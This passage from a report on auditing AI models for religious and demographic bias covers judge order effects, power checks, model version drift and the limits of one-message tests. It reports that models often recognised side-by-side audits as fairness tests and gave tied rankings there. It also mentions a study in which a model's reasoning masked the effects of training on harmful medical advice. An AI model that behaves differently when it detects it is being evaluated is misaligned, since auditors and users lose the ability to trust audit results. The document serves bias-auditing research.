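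An earlier benchmark on charitable aid reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction, and none of their 12 tests for a difference between rating and ranking was significant. Their study doesn't support Young and Matthews's summary of it, which says that the choice between rating and ranking had effects comparable to those of demographics.

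The order of the list had an effect comparable to that of demographics. Applicants listed first gained 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same outcome, though the study wasn't precise enough to establish that the order effect was larger. The auditor of a chat assistant doesn't send it lists of users, but a judge that compares two replies side by side could also favor whichever comes first. Scoring one reply at a time avoids this.

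The lack of significant results is more convincing here than in many audits because Vohra and Ravikiran measured how large an effect they could have missed. In the job applicant rankings, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest one in the charity study, but only after adding 12,000 observations. The loan and triage rankings were still too imprecise to do the same. They also added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't reliably distinguish the smaller disparities from zero.

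The religious audit can copy this. The auditor first compares two unchanged sets of replies to the no-disclosure version. The analysis should find no gap, apart from the occasional false alarm. The auditor then replaces 24 answers per 2,000 in one set with refusals and checks whether the judge and the analysis recover the 1.2-point gap. This catches mistakes in the scoring and the code that a sample-size formula would not reveal.

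Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a difference created by their own test design. In an extra test of different instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but the schedule for assigning names happened to put Black names on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new instructions fell to about 0.01 points. Sending every request in all 24 conditions prevents this problem, but the auditor should check the balance again whenever replies are missing or an analysis uses only part of the data.

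Models may also recognise an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them identical applications side by side and asked what the request was for, 89% of their answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models gave tied rankings in all these comparisons and in those where the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When shown one application at a time, they never described the request as a fairness test. Sending one version per conversation is therefore safer, although "I'm a Muslim" before a question about a locked phone may still look suspicious.

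Afterwards, the auditor can ask the assistant in a new conversation what it thinks the request is for. The question should be open-ended, because when Vohra and Ravikiran offered answer choices that included a fairness test, the models chose it for 74% of the lists that contained no demographic contrast.

### How long the result lasts

An audit describes a model on the day of the test, and the provider can change the model afterwards. Facchini measured how quickly results go out of date by repeating the investment audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

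Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Its dated version name and the prompts were unchanged. It favoured founders from elite universities by 0.47 standard deviations in 2025 and by 0.37 in 2026. The overall pattern of nine effects had changed significantly, although no single change remained significant after correction with names as the units of analysis. Five weeks later, Facchini found no further detectable change.

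This is fairly good evidence that something changed while the model name stayed the same, but it doesn't show what. The first round also didn't record which model answered, so identifying it relies on the saved code.

The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs, including those with replacement models, but its size and form varied. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who measured only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

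Companies give little warning of such changes. Facchini found that Google stated no notice period for stable versions of its models, while the other companies' stated periods ranged from two or three weeks to six months. In both cases where stated and actual notice could be compared, the company gave three months instead of its stated six. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one version of Gemini to its successor, while the old version's name continued to work.

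None of this concerns religion, but a gap of one or two percentage points in refusals could easily change with a new model version. Facchini recommends that every response identify its model version and that organisations repeat an audit when the model changes rather than on a fixed date. The auditor should save the model version with each reply, along with the time and all the settings.

Whether a model reasons before answering is one of the settings that matter. Kaplan trained a small model on harmful medical advice and then tested it on unrelated questions. When the model reasoned before answering, it seemed unaffected even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful examples grew. An audit of religious bias should cover each reasoning mode that users can select.

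As a quick check between full audits, the auditor can resend a few hundred no-disclosure requests every week. A jump in the overall refusal rate would be a sign that the model has changed. A stable rate would be weaker evidence that it hasn't, since refusals could rise for one religion and fall for another.

### What the test leaves out

Most audits send requests through the interface that companies provide for developers. The consumer app may add instructions, safety filters and memory, so its replies can differ. The auditor should repeat part of the test in the app with real accounts, even though this is slow and gives less control.

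A stored note also imitates an assistant's memory poorly. After a year of use, an assistant might have stored a user's questions about Ramadan, a quarrel with a brother and the name of a local mosque. Abeliuk and colleagues point out that a one-message test captures only the first appearance of a cue, while small effects may build up over a conversation. After a refusal, one user might rephrase the request and get an answer, while another gives up. To study this, the auditor could script two or three follow-up messages and count how many users of each religion eventually get help.

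The average gap also depends on the mix of requests, even when the replies stay the same. Suppose the gap between Muslims and Christians is 0.5 points on 90% of the auditor's requests and 7.5 points on the other 10%, which concern travel documents and money transfers. The average is 1.2 points. If Muslim users send the second kind of request 30% of the time, the average gap on the requests they send is 2.6 points.

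Companies could calculate such weights from their records, as OpenAI did when it tested names on real conversations. An outside auditor would need volunteers to donate their chats, and people who talk to an assistant about their faith may be especially reluctant to do so.
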